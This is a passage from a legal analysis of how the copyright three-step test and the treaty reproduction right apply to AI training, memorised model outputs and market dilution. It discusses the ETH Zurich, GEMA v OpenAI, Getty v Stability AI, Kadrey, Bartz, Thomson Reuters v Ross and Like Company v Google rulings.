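The Stockholm records also support reading the conditions as cumulative. In the 1967 committee's photocopying example, payment could help justify an exception only if there was no conflict with normal exploitation. The committee also moved the normal exploitation condition ahead of the prejudice condition because it thought this order was more logical for interpreting the rule. WIPO's 1978 guide to the Berne Convention likewise treats the conditions as cumulative.

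The scholars reply that the wording does not exclude an overall assessment, and that neither source is decisive. The records are only a supplementary means of interpretation, and WIPO did not present its guide as authoritative. Kur adds that the delegates of 1967 were worried about photocopiers. They could not have foreseen how important access to information would become, or that publishers would be able to lock their works by technical means. But Kur acknowledges that they could not have foreseen the scale of digital copying either, which gives authors a stronger claim to protection.

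A more modest reply accepts that every condition applies. Kur quotes a 2003 study for WIPO by Sam Ricketson, a leading authority on the Berne Convention, who concluded that the step on normal exploitation includes non-economic considerations. On this reading, a tribunal can ask whether the copyright owner *should* control a use. Ricketson would require a clear public interest that goes beyond the users' convenience. This argument fits the text better than an overall balance does, and it has some basis in the panel's report, which gave "normal" a normative meaning. The strict reading is more convincing on whether failing one condition is enough to rule out an exception, but the scholars have a stronger case on what counts as failing.

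### A library's scanning service under both readings

A Swiss dispute shows where the choice of reading matters. The library of ETH Zurich, a public university, scanned journal articles on request and emailed them to users. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Switzerland*, the publishers Elsevier, Springer and Thieme sued to stop the service. The Zurich Commercial Court (2014) banned it in April, but the Swiss Federal Supreme Court allowed it that November in *140 III 616* (2014).

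Swiss law lets people copy works for private use and have somebody else make the copies. The publishers sold articles online, but the Supreme Court held that ETH's library did not compete with them directly, since it could scan only individual articles on request and could not offer a whole database, as Wolters Kluwer reports. The court also found that the exception passed the three-step test. *Swiss Supreme Court* (2015), a blog summary of the case, gives two reasons: the publishers had not shown any lost revenue, and they received a share of a copying levy. ETH apparently paid about €12,000 a year under the levy.

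A WTO panel following the music ruling might have found this evidence less convincing. Switzerland would have had the burden of proof, so the publishers' failure to prove a loss would not have decided the case. The panel would also have considered everyone entitled to order scans, not just those who did.

Suppose the evidence had shown that the scans replaced a significant share of the publishers' sales of single articles. Under the strict reading, the exception would conflict with normal exploitation and fail, regardless of the levy and the benefit to researchers. Under the declaration's reading, a tribunal would weigh the lost sales against the levy and that benefit, and the exception might pass, although €12,000 would be poor compensation for a large loss.

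The exception could pass under either reading if the scans replaced hardly any sales, and would probably fail under both if the library made every journal free to read online. The readings produce different results mainly when an exception causes real losses in an existing or likely market but also brings a substantial public benefit or pays the owners. An exception for AI training that displaced licence sales but compensated authors would be one such case.

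### How much weight the rereadings carry

The declaration does not bind any government or tribunal. In international law, the writings of leading scholars are only a subsidiary means of determining the rules. The Vienna Convention gives more weight to a later agreement between a treaty's parties about its meaning, and to later practice that shows such an agreement. The declaration's thirty experts are not parties to the treaty, so they cannot create either. Kur points out that an adopted panel report is not such an agreement either, but later panels should at least consider it. They have no similar duty to consider a scholarly declaration.

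Geiger, Kur and Senftleben all signed the declaration, so their readings are also less independent of one another than they may seem. The influence of these readings therefore depends on whether they persuade governments and courts.

National courts have taken different approaches to the test:

| Court | Dispute | Use of the test |
|---|---|---|
| French Supreme Court, 2006 | Copy protection on a DVD | Strict: private copying could not override the protection if it conflicted with normal exploitation |
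| Swiss Federal Supreme Court, 2007 | Fees for electronic press clippings | Exception passed, with statutory payment protecting the owners |
| Barcelona Court of Appeal, 2008 | Google's stored copies of web content | Flexible: the court drew on American fair use |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court, 2014 | ETH's scanning service | Exception passed, with no proven loss and a levy |

In the French case, which concerned the film *Mulholland Drive*, a consumer and a consumer association won in the Paris Court of Appeal, which held that the seller could not block private copying without an express legal basis. The Supreme Court overturned that judgment, and the declaration's signatories cite the reversal as an example of the approach they oppose.

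The Barcelona court went furthest in the other direction. Kur reports that it treated the Spanish version of the test as a guide to the limits of the owner's rights, then applied the four American fair use factors, which are not in Spanish law. Kur welcomes the court's willingness to balance interests but finds it problematic that the judges felt free to disregard statutory restrictions. The declaration is more cautious and supports new exceptions by courts only where their own legal system allows them.

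The Swiss decisions are more compatible with the strict reading. In *Electronic press clips* (2007), newspaper publishers tried to stop a collecting society from charging clipping services for copies of their articles. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that the private-use exception could cover these services. It found no breach of the test because the exception was narrow, left normal exploitation unaffected and protected the owners through statutory payment. Since the exception passed every step, the court did not need to offset a failure on one step with a good result on another.

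Geiger, Griffiths and Hilty also cite a German Federal Supreme Court ruling on a public library's photocopying service as an example of flexible interpretation. That ruling, the French decision and the first Swiss decision all came before the declaration. The Barcelona judgment came about two months after it but relied on American law. These rulings show that judges can interpret the test flexibly, but there is no clear example of a court basing its decision on the declaration.

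The declaration has had more visible influence on academic work. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2020) later coordinated an international instrument on permitted uses of copyright works, which some of the declaration's drafters helped to write. Senftleben's *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* (2026) argues that suitably designed exceptions for AI training can satisfy all three steps.

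Governments' own conduct could eventually give one of these readings more authority. Kur warns that if countries and later panels keep following the music report without questioning it, their practice may come to look like a common agreement on what the test means. A looser reading could gain the same standing if many countries adopted broad exceptions and their treaty partners accepted them. A handful of rulings from four European countries, one of them openly strict, falls far short of agreement among the WTO's 166 members.

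## Whether training copies fall under the treaties at all

Scholars on both sides of the debate over the three-step test usually assume that copying works to train a model requires an exception. The test applies only to exceptions to rights that the treaties protect. If training copies fall outside the reproduction right, a country can allow them without satisfying the test, although it must still give foreign authors whatever control or payment it gives its own. Senftleben argues that they do fall outside it in *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test*, and argues as a fallback that training exceptions can pass all three steps. On this view, the test matters only where a country or region has written it into its own law.

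### What the 1996 conference left open

Senftleben first developed the argument about text and data mining in research. It starts from Article 9(1) of the Berne Convention, which gives authors control over reproduction "in any manner or form" but does not define reproduction. The delegates who adopted the article in 1967 had photocopiers in mind, not copies that exist only as a step in a computer process. To resolve the ambiguity, Senftleben consults the records of the 1996 conference that produced the WCT.

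Article 7 of the draft treaty put to that conference would have closed the gap by extending the reproduction right to "direct and indirect reproduction", whether permanent or temporary. Even a copy in a computer's working memory would have counted. Countries could then have allowed such copies without the rightsholder's permission only under exceptions that passed the three-step test. Many delegations objected. Singapore worried about the effect on researchers, libraries and private users. Denmark, Sweden and Norway argued that purely transient copies made in a technical process were not reproductions and so needed no exception. Switzerland, Australia and the African countries took similar positions, and the committee deleted the article.

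The agreed statement on digital storage took its place. The statement's first sentence, which applies the reproduction right fully in the digital environment, had unanimous support in committee. The second, which treats electronic storage as a reproduction, was controversial. The conference adopted the whole statement by 51 votes to 5, with 30 abstentions. More than forty of the 130 participating countries did not take part in the vote. Brazil, which voted against the statement, said the delegates had never agreed on what "storage" meant.

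Senftleben infers that governments kept the freedom to decide on each new category of copying as it appeared. On this view, Article 9(1) does not cover copying for automated analysis until governments agree that reproduction includes it. Senftleben treats such copying as a new category because developers assemble training collections for software to process, not for people to read. In support, Senftleben cites a 1982 committee of government experts, convened by WIPO and UNESCO, which linked reproduction to fixing works in a form stable enough "to permit their communication to an individual".

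### Copies that nobody enjoys

Tatsuhiro Ueno, a Japanese copyright scholar, uses a related idea to justify Japan's open exception, Article 30-4. He argues that copyright need not cover a use that does not aim to let anyone enjoy the work, because the law has no need to guarantee the author a chance to be paid for it. Rosanna Ducato and Alain Strowel make a similar point about EU law, arguing that text and data mining uses a work only as a source of other information, not "as a work".

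Japan's legislature did not take this reasoning to its conclusion. It wrote Article 30-4 as a limitation on copyright and withheld it where the use would unreasonably prejudice the owner. If copyright did not cover the uses Article 30-4 permits, the law would need neither the limitation nor the safeguard. Article 30-4 is therefore better evidence that a country may adopt a broad exception than that the right itself is narrow.

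The idea also suits some kinds of analysis better than others. Michael Carroll, an American copyright scholar, defends research mining by arguing that its lasting results are facts and contain too little original expression to count as copies. A table showing how often a word appears in ten thousand novels fits that description. A song generator fits it less well, since its developer uses recordings to build a product that makes music for people to enjoy. The argument can still apply, because nobody needs to listen to the training recordings, but only if the training is treated as separate from the product.

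### Why stored copies probably count

The main objection to Senftleben's argument is the treaty's wording, since a complete digital file of a novel is a copy in any ordinary sense. Senftleben accepts that mining often requires a stable collection of works, and that new technology alone cannot take copying outside Article 9(1), since the article would then become obsolete. The argument therefore has to rely on the purpose of the copying.

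The purpose of a copy normally matters later, when a country justifies an exception. The delegates of 1967 discussed even a small number of photocopies for scientific use as reproductions that needed an exception. It would be odd if the reproduction right covered those photocopies but not a company's download of a million books.

The historical materials also give the argument too little support. The delegates in 1996 disagreed about browsing, caching and streaming, where a copy may last for seconds. That reveals little about a collection that a developer keeps on disk for years. The 1982 committee referred to what a stored form permits, regardless of why someone made it, and an employee with access to the collection could open a file and read it. The committee also generally agreed that putting a work into a computer system for storage included at least reproducing it on a machine-readable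 medium.

The argument is stronger for the copies that software briefly loads into memory during training. The conference records show disagreement about these copies, and at least one country has adopted the argument in legislation. Dutch law provides that certain transient or incidental copies are not reproductions, but only if they have no independent economic significance, which would be hard to show for training. *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training Done for “Research”* (Rosati, 2025) cites the same requirement as one reason the EU's exception for temporary copies would hardly ever apply to AI training. Even a country that accepted the argument for copies in memory would need an exception for the downloads that come before them.

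Officials and scholars who have examined training under national or EU law mostly treat it as reproduction. The U.S. Copyright Office's report of May 2025 concludes that the steps needed to build a dataset of copyrighted works "clearly implicate the right of reproduction", and that training does too. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, also considers that training involves reproduction. Rosati, a law professor at Stockholm University, quotes the Copyright Office's report in a post on The IPKat, *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI*, and is more emphatic. The post argues that training engages the right several times, that it does not matter whether a copy is permanent or temporary, and that those who think otherwise are "incorrect" both technically and legally.

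These views carry less weight on the treaty question than their confident wording suggests. The Copyright Office was interpreting an American statute, and Rosati relies largely on European legislation and case law, which may protect authors more than Berne requires. Senftleben likewise describes the EU's decision to regulate mining through exceptions as extra protection that it chose to give. This is consistent with the treaties, but it means that Senftleben cannot cite those laws as support, so the argument relies on an inference from a conference that never discussed mining. A government that wanted to be safe would assume that its training law has to pass the three-step test.

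### Whether the finished model is a copy

Model weights raise a separate issue because users may be able to extract works the model was trained on. Two courts addressed this issue within a week of each other in November 2025 and reached opposite results.

LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) is a Munich regional court's judgment of 11 November in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, a German collecting society for music, sued over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The lyrics were in the training data of OpenAI's models 4 and 4o. GEMA's lawyers switched off web search and asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were. It responded with versions of the lyrics, some altered or incomplete.

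OpenAI argued that its models store no texts, only parameters that reflect patterns across all the training data. It said that no identifiable set of data in the model embodied a particular song, and that the model produced a sequence of words only when it processed a user's request. OpenAI also complained that GEMA had provoked the results by repeating its questions and setting up customised chatbots as "experts" on song lyrics.

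The court found for GEMA on the main points. It held that comparing the original lyrics with the model's answers to simple prompts was enough to establish that the model had memorised them. It treated memorisation as reproduction because the lyrics were physically fixed in the model and a user could make them perceptible indirectly. GEMA did not have to identify a distinct block of data, because a work split across the model's parameters is still fixed there. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains that storing the works as probability values made no difference.

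The court also held that Germany's version of the EU's mining exception covered the copies OpenAI made to compile its training material, but not the memorised copies in the model, because those did not merely prepare for analysis. On this reasoning, a developer could comply with the exception at every earlier stage and still infringe if its model memorised copyrighted text. OpenAI told the court that no current technique could make a trained model unlearn a particular text, so the developer might not be able to correct the problem afterwards.

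The English High Court had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* on 4 November. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about the training, which took place outside the United Kingdom. It relied instead on a statute that forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" of a work, and argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was such a copy because its maker had copied Getty's photographs to create it. The court accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy, but held that it must still be a copy of the work. The weights did not meet that requirement because they had never stored the photographs, although training on the photographs had altered them.

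The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Getty's claim depended on how Stability AI had made its model and did not require Getty to show that the model contained its pictures, whereas GEMA had shown that the model in its case output particular lyrics. A court could accept both results by treating a model as a copy only of the works it can reproduce on a simple request. The reasoning is harder to reconcile, because the English court focused on what the weights store and the Munich court on what a user can retrieve from them. An English court might have to choose between these approaches in a case about memorised photographs.

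The Munich court extended its reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against the song generator Suno in a case about six songs, among them "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which lose some detail in compression but are still copies. An MP3 file also contains only numbers, so the comparison is a good reply to the objection that weights are only numbers. It is less persuasive in another respect, because an MP3 file encodes one recording, while a model uses the same weights to produce every output.

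Critics think the Munich court went too far in *GEMA v OpenAI*. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that treating incidental memorisation as infringement stretches "reproduction" well beyond its intended scope and undermines the purpose of the EU's mining exceptions. The blog TechnoLlama described parts of the reasoning as helpful and others as unconvincing.

None of these rulings is necessarily final. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de, says the Suno judgment was not yet final when the court issued it. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Hogan Lovells reports that both sides in the OpenAI case suggested asking the EU's Court of Justice for guidance, but the Munich court decided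 the matter itself.

The courts in *GEMA v OpenAI* and *Getty* applied national and EU law, not the Berne Convention, but the Munich court's approach in *GEMA* has a parallel in the history of the treaties. In 1992 a WIPO expert committee considered defining reproduction by whether a person could perceive the work with the aid of a machine. Senftleben uses this criterion to exclude copies made only for analysis. Memorised lyrics meet it, because a user can prompt the model for them and read them. So a country that accepted Senftleben's argument about training copies would still have reason to apply the three-step test to a law that let developers distribute models containing memorised works.

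### The test within EU law

The scope of the treaty right makes less difference in the European Union, because EU law contains both a broad reproduction right and the three-step test. Article 2 of the 2001 copyright directive covers reproduction, whether direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, which is close to the wording the 1996 conference dropped. Article 5(5) limits the directive's exceptions to cases that meet the three steps. Article 7(2) of the 2019 directive extends that condition to the mining exceptions in its Articles 3 and 4. An EU court therefore has to apply the test to those exceptions even if Senftleben is right about Berne.

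Scholars disagree about how far the test should limit the mining exceptions. Senftleben argues in Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* that the EU's AI Act seemed to have settled whether the exceptions apply to such training, since it refers to them in connection with generative models and requires developers to respect owners' opt-outs. He warns against using the test as a "backdoor" to make the exceptions inapplicable to generative AI. The IPKat post replies that Article 7(2) only restates what international law already requires of every exception. The Munich court's approach is closer to the IPKat view. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, the court held that the mining exceptions apply only as long as the copying does not interfere with owners' interests in exploiting their works.

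The treaty question still affects what the EU may do in future. If Berne covers training copies, the EU would still be bound by the test if it repealed Article 7(2), and another WTO member could challenge an exception that fails it. If Berne does not cover them, the EU's legislature could remove the condition. The question matters more for Singapore. Its exception for computational data analysis contains no three-step clause, so an objection based on the test would have to rely on the treaties.

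## Special cases and normal exploitation: the first two steps applied to training

Most officials and scholars treat the copies that developers make in training as reproductions. If they are right, a country that allows training without permission must show that its exception covers only certain special cases and does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the works. No WTO panel has applied these conditions to AI, but the music ruling of 2000 offers a method, and several American judgments deal with the same markets. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice applied the whole test to training in *Like Company v Google*.

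### Is analysis for any purpose a special case?

The music panel wanted an exception to be clearly defined and narrow. Exceptions for data analysis are fairly well defined. Singapore's sets out its conditions in detail, and the EU's definition of mining is broad but easy enough to understand. Some doubt remains about its scope, since Stober and Dornis deny that mining includes generative training. The panel tolerated vague wording in the homestyle exemption because American courts had applied it consistently for more than twenty years. Japan's exception dates from 2018 and the EU's from 2019, so courts there have had much less time to settle their meaning.

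The requirement that an exception be narrow is harder to meet. The exceptions in Japan, Singapore and Article 4 of the EU directive are open to commercial users, apply to nearly every kind of work and set no limit on the number of copies. The music panel counted everyone who was entitled to use the exemption, whether or not they did. Since anyone may copy works for analysis under these exceptions, a government would gain little by arguing that only a few companies can afford to train a large model.

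The result depends on what a tribunal compares the exception with. In the music case, the panel took the bars, restaurants and shops that the drafters of the loudspeaker right had in mind and asked what share of them the exception exempted. The reproduction right has no such natural group, because it applies to anyone who copies, from publishers to photocopying shops to pirates. An exception for analysis looks narrow when compared with all of that copying, but if the tribunal considers only companies that copy works to train models, the exception exempts every one of them. The wider comparison seems more faithful to the treaties, which grant a single right over reproduction and no separate right over training, but a panel worried about the scale of training could choose the narrower one.

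A government could also rely on the exception's purpose, since the panel wrote that "special" suggests a distinctive objective. Japan can say that its exception covers only uses in which nobody enjoys the work. "Information analysis", however, describes a technique that people can use for almost any purpose. A medical researcher looking for drug interactions analyses text, and so does a company building a cheaper substitute for the publications it copies. As software handles a larger share of text and images, an exception defined by technique will also cover a growing share of copying.

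The commercial exceptions probably pass this step, though not comfortably. Singapore's case is stronger because it requires lawful access and bans using the copies for any other purpose, and the EU's exception doesn't cover works whose owners have opted out.

American fair use is harder to assess because it contains no rule about training. A challenger would argue that nobody can predict from four general factors whether a developer may train on a book, and could cite the conflicting judgments of 2025. The United States could reply that the panel accepted the homestyle exemption even though American courts had used as many as eight factors to apply it. That reply will be stronger once appeals courts have ruled on generative models.

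### Licences for training data

Owners have their best arguments on normal exploitation, because the test under the music ruling is whether the permitted uses compete with the ways owners ordinarily earn money. *The three‐step test in international copyright*, a 2026 article in the *American Business Law Journal*, applies this standard to generative AI and finds that it leaves less room for exceptions than most governments suppose. *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room*, a summary by the same authors published by Wolters Kluwer, argues that payment cannot rescue an exception that conflicts with normal exploitation. It identifies possible conflicts in the market for training licences, in outputs that copy protected expression, and in outputs that copy no particular work but take customers from existing works.

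The argument about licences is that if developers can copy works for free, owners lose the fees they would otherwise charge. As evidence that a licensing market exists, the journal article cites the U.S. Copyright Office's observations and the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The Copyright Alliance's *Five Problems with Foreign Government AI Copyright Proposals*, which argues for copyright owners, describes exponential growth in the number and variety of licensing deals. It warns that overly broad exceptions could undermine this market while it is still emerging.

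The settlement is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The judge had already accepted the training as fair use, so only the claim about pirated copies remained. The developer settled that claim for about $3,000 per book, covering nearly half a million books, but a publisher selling permission to train might get far more or far less. Ordinary licensing deals are better evidence, although a developer may sign one partly to avoid a lawsuit or to get access to an archive that is not online.

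A deeper problem is that the market for training licences depends on the law whose validity is in question. Developers buy licences where the law requires them, or where they fear a court will say it does. In a country with an open exception, few developers will buy licences, so the government can claim that its exception costs owners nothing. Owners can reply that any use would have a licensing market if the law required a licence, so any exception destroys one.

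American judges have faced this problem under the fair use factor on market effects, and they disagree. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in 2025 to count lost licence fees, because the factor would then favour the copyright owner in every case. Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz* that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market for training licences. By contrast, the Delaware court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* counted the effect on a potential market for AI training data.

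The WTO panel avoided both circular arguments by counting only markets that mattered economically and that already existed or were reasonably likely to develop. It also looked for licensing practice outside the United States when it examined the homestyle exemption. A country with an open exception therefore could not safely rely on the lack of a licensing market at home if publishers were selling training licences elsewhere. The panel's approach is better for copyright owners on this point than *Bartz* or *Kadrey*.

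This does not mean that every work has a training market worth protecting. The journal article's clearest example of one that does is a work created for training, such as a curated dataset. The circularity largely disappears here because training is the main reason anyone would buy the work, and free copying would take away most of its sales. For such works, Japan would probably have to rely on the clause that withdraws its exception where a use unreasonably prejudices the owner. Singapore's lawful access requirement gives more protection, since a developer has to pay for the dataset and the seller can set a price that reflects its use in training.

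An old forum post is near the other extreme, because no developer would contact its writer under any law. Negotiating with millions of such people would cost more than the licences were worth. A government could argue that an exception takes no real income from them, but the music ruling makes this argument risky. Bars could not negotiate with each composer either, and collecting societies solved that problem by charging standard fees, so high transaction costs are a better reason for collective licensing than for free use.

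An opt-out exception is easier to defend in this market than an open one, because an owner who can refuse permission can still sell a licence. The journal article calls this defence "less comfortable than it looks". Individual authors may not know how to reserve their works, a reservation cannot remove works from models that developers have already trained, and owners can seldom check whether a developer abroad has respected it. The article cites a report by the internet company Cloudflare that the AI search company Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to get round websites' instructions to bots. It also objects, separately, that the reservation is a forbidden formality.

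The Perplexity example is less damaging to the exception than it might seem, because a developer that ignores a valid reservation loses the exception, as the paper acknowledges. The law therefore has not permitted the copying. Past training is a more serious problem. If most of a work's value to developers lay in its inclusion in the large collections they have already built, the right to refuse future copying may be worth little.

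### Outputs that reproduce a work

Some models produce text or pictures close to the works they were trained on. Scholars call one version of this the "Snoopy problem", after the cartoon dog, who appears in so many pictures that an image model can learn to draw him. A user who can get a convincing picture of Snoopy from a model may have less reason to buy one from the copyright owner.

That would plainly compete with normal exploitation, but it is doubtful that an exception for training is responsible. Senftleben, writing for Wolters Kluwer, points out that such an exception covers the copying done to train a model, not the model's outputs. Owners can still enforce their exclusive rights directly against an infringing output, so they do not need the three-step test to stop it. The journal article concedes that the relevance of outputs to a training exception remains contested.

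Senftleben's argument is more persuasive as long as the exception covers only training. The Munich court read the EU's exception this way when it held that memorised lyrics in OpenAI's models fell outside it. Japan's wording supports the same reading, since a person who asks for a picture of a cartoon character generally wants to enjoy it. A law that also exempted memorised copies or recognisable outputs would be much harder to defend.

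Copyright owners might answer that the right to sue over outputs is of little use if they cannot see those outputs. Most outputs appear in private conversations, and an author would have to prompt a model repeatedly to find out what it can reproduce. If training required permission, authors would have more control, because a licence could require filters or audits. This is a good reason for a government to attach such safeguards to its exception, but a weaker one for finding that the exception itself conflicts with normal exploitation, because owners face the same problem with models that others train unlawfully.

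Keeping inputs and outputs apart has become controversial. Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, criticised the Advocate General's line of questioning about the separation in the *Like Company* hearing as "particularly problematic" in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* (2026). The Advocate General's later opinion nevertheless dealt with training and chatbot answers in separate parts.

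### Market dilution

The hardest question concerns outputs that infringe nobody's copyright. A model trained on romance novels can produce new ones with different plots, characters and sentences. If readers buy enough of these, human novelists lose sales even though none of them can point to a copied passage. This effect is usually called market dilution.

The journal article calls its version "functional substitution at scale". This would require outputs that serve the same purpose as human works, that users regard as interchangeable with them, and that displace them across a whole segment of the market, or foreseeably will. The article cites Amazon's decision to restrict submissions to its Kindle self-publishing service after a flood of AI-generated books. The decision is good evidence that the supply of books had risen sharply, but it doesn't show whether readers were buying AI books in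 place of human ones. A tribunal would want sales figures for that.

They also rely on Chhabria's remark in *Kadrey* that "indirect substitution is still substitution". Chhabria thought dilution could often defeat a fair use defence, but ruled for Meta because the authors had produced no meaningful evidence that it was happening to their books. Alsup took the opposite view in *Bartz*. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books, and did not consider this a harm that copyright law addresses. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* is closer to Chhabria's view and argues that functional substitution is relevant to the three-step test even though it is not a formal criterion of infringement.

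Senftleben rejects the dilution argument because he considers style unprotected, like the ideas that TRIPS and the WCT both exclude from copyright. Authors have never had a right to stop others from writing in the same genre or manner, so income that depends on not having such rivals cannot be part of the normal exploitation of a work. He also stresses the word "the" in "the work". A general fall in demand for human writing does not show that anyone has taken over the market for a particular novel.

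The point about "the work" proves less than Senftleben needs. The music panel applied the same wording, yet it measured losses across the collecting societies' whole repertoire and never asked what an individual song had lost. A tribunal could do the same with novels. However, the cases differ in how the loss arises. When a bar played a song for free, the song's composer lost a fee for that use. When a model writes a romance, a new product causes the lost sale, and a novelist whose book was in the training collection loses no more than one whose book was left out.

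This also makes causation a problem. Senftleben observes that if a court removed the exception, developers could still train on openly available material and on works whose owners agreed to license them, and the resulting models might still imitate a broad range of human work. Only the additional competition that unlicensed copying makes possible would then count against the exception, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it. An opt-out does not solve the problem either, because a novelist who opts out every book faces the same competition from models trained on everyone else's.

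The evidence could be stronger in a narrow market. A company that trains a music generator on nearly all the recordings it can find, then sells background music to video producers who used to license those recordings, competes for the same customers. It might also struggle to build as good a product from old or freely licensed music alone. The country defending an exception carries the burden of proof, so it could not just say that the size of the effect was unknown. It would still have a good legal answer, whatever the sales figures showed, because copyright does not protect ideas or style.

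*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* involved more direct competition. ROSS wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions in plain language. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, each with a question and four to six passages from court opinions. The contractor took many of the questions from the headnotes in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. ROSS's engine returned passages from a bank of about ten million uncopyrighted opinions. Its answers did not copy the headnotes, but ROSS advertised against Westlaw, ROSS executives hoped to replace it, and some law firms did switch.

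In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the Third Circuit appeals court held that this was not fair use. Writing for the court, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) emphasised that ROSS aspired to be a direct competitor and used the material for a highly similar purpose. She also noted that Thomson Reuters had itself trained an AI search function on the headnotes. This matters for the treaty test because it shows an owner already earning money by training on its own works, so there is no need to assume a licensing market.

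The case suggests a more defensible version of the dilution argument. A conflict with normal exploitation is much easier to show when a developer copies one company's works to build a replacement for that company's product than when a general model adds to the competition all writers face. The Third Circuit called the dispute an ordinary copyright case and stressed that ROSS's system was not generative. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect the reasoning to be tested almost immediately in pending AI litigation.

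### What a finding of conflict would rule out

Senftleben also has a practical objection. An exception that conflicts with normal exploitation fails regardless of its other terms, so a finding that generative AI inevitably causes such a conflict would rule out paid exceptions as well as free ones. Legislatures could no longer let developers train in return for a levy. They would have to enforce copyright in full and hope that developers bought licences. Senftleben expects the owners of large catalogues to benefit most from this, and doubts that individual authors would receive a fair share of the money. He would deal with displacement at the third step, where payment can affect the outcome.

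This objection has limited force as an interpretation of the treaties. An unwelcome result does not show that a rule means something else, and the drafters of 1967 intended to prohibit some copying outright. The objection is more persuasive as a warning to authors' groups that favour a levy, because governments could not adopt one if the dilution argument were accepted in full.

The journal article's authors avoid the most drastic result by sorting training into tiers.

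| Legal treatment | Training that qualifies |
|---|---|
| Free to proceed | Genuinely non-commercial research, or training with effective and verifiable safeguards against substitution |
| Levy based on verifiable market impact | Commercial training whose outputs are at least moderately transformative |
| Author's permission | Training on works created for AI training, or training for less transformative outputs that compete at scale with human works in a defined market |

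They expect most training to need a levy, which in practice brings them fairly close to Senftleben, who also favours payment for commercial training. But they would require permission for training that enables low-transformative outputs that compete at scale, whereas Senftleben would allow it for a fee so long as the outputs took only ideas and style.

The tiers would be difficult to turn into law. A developer makes its copies before anyone knows what users will ask of the model, and the same general model can write an original poem or a close imitation of a thriller. Deciding which tier applies would often require evidence gathered after release. A rule that depended on how transformative future outputs were might also have trouble meeting the first step of the test, which requires a clearly defined exception. The tier for works created for training avoids this problem because a developer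 can usually tell when it is copying a commercial dataset.

The journal article argues that the EU's framework as a whole fails the test. It argues that fair use is in a better position because American courts can consider licensing markets and indirect substitution case by case. It adds that courts must not dismiss existing licensing markets as hypothetical. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both declined to count lost training fees, so neither gives the licensing market the weight the article calls for.

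Fair use and the treaties also differ in structure. An American court weighs market harm alongside three other factors, and a highly transformative purpose can count heavily against that harm. Under the strict reading of the three-step test, a serious enough conflict with normal exploitation disqualifies an exception by itself. American law could therefore excuse some training that the treaties do not, even if most fair use decisions complied with them.

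### The Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company v Google*

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice began with an article published in July 2023 by Like Company, which runs several free Hungarian websites funded by advertising. The article reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarize it. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answer gave the measurements of a special pool and described public criticism of the plan, neither of which the article had mentioned.

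Like Company sued Google in Budapest, alleging that Google had used its articles to train Gemini's models and had reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. It relied on the right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the answers.

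*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), delivered on 3 November 2026, recommends that the Court refuse to answer the training questions because they are hypothetical. Nothing in the case supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles. In any event, Szpunar does not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, which is all that the publishers' right covers. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had already urged the Court to be cautious with the case.

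Szpunar answers the training questions anyway, to assist the Court, while warning that some of his views on them are provisional. He considers that the EU's mining exception generally permits training on protected works. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits that Szpunar places on this permission. Developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or bypass technical protection, and they must respect valid opt-outs.

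He then applies the three-step test and finds that it does not call for a different result. In his view, mining for training is a special case, does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the works, and does not unreasonably prejudice their owners. The journal article reaches the opposite conclusion about the same exception.

Szpunar accepts much of the owners' case in his finding on normal exploitation. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, lists the statements about markets on which the opinion relies. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. He also says that individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs, and that copyright does not protect owners against competition as such. This last point is close to Senftleben's answer on dilution.

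A WTO panel might find this combination harder to accept. The music panel's description of a conflict closely fits an exception that reduces revenue in an existing market, and that panel gave little weight to the difficulty of licensing. The EU could reply that its opt-out leaves owners free to sell licences for any work they reserve. Japan and Singapore could not make that argument, so the opinion helps them less than its general approval of training might suggest.

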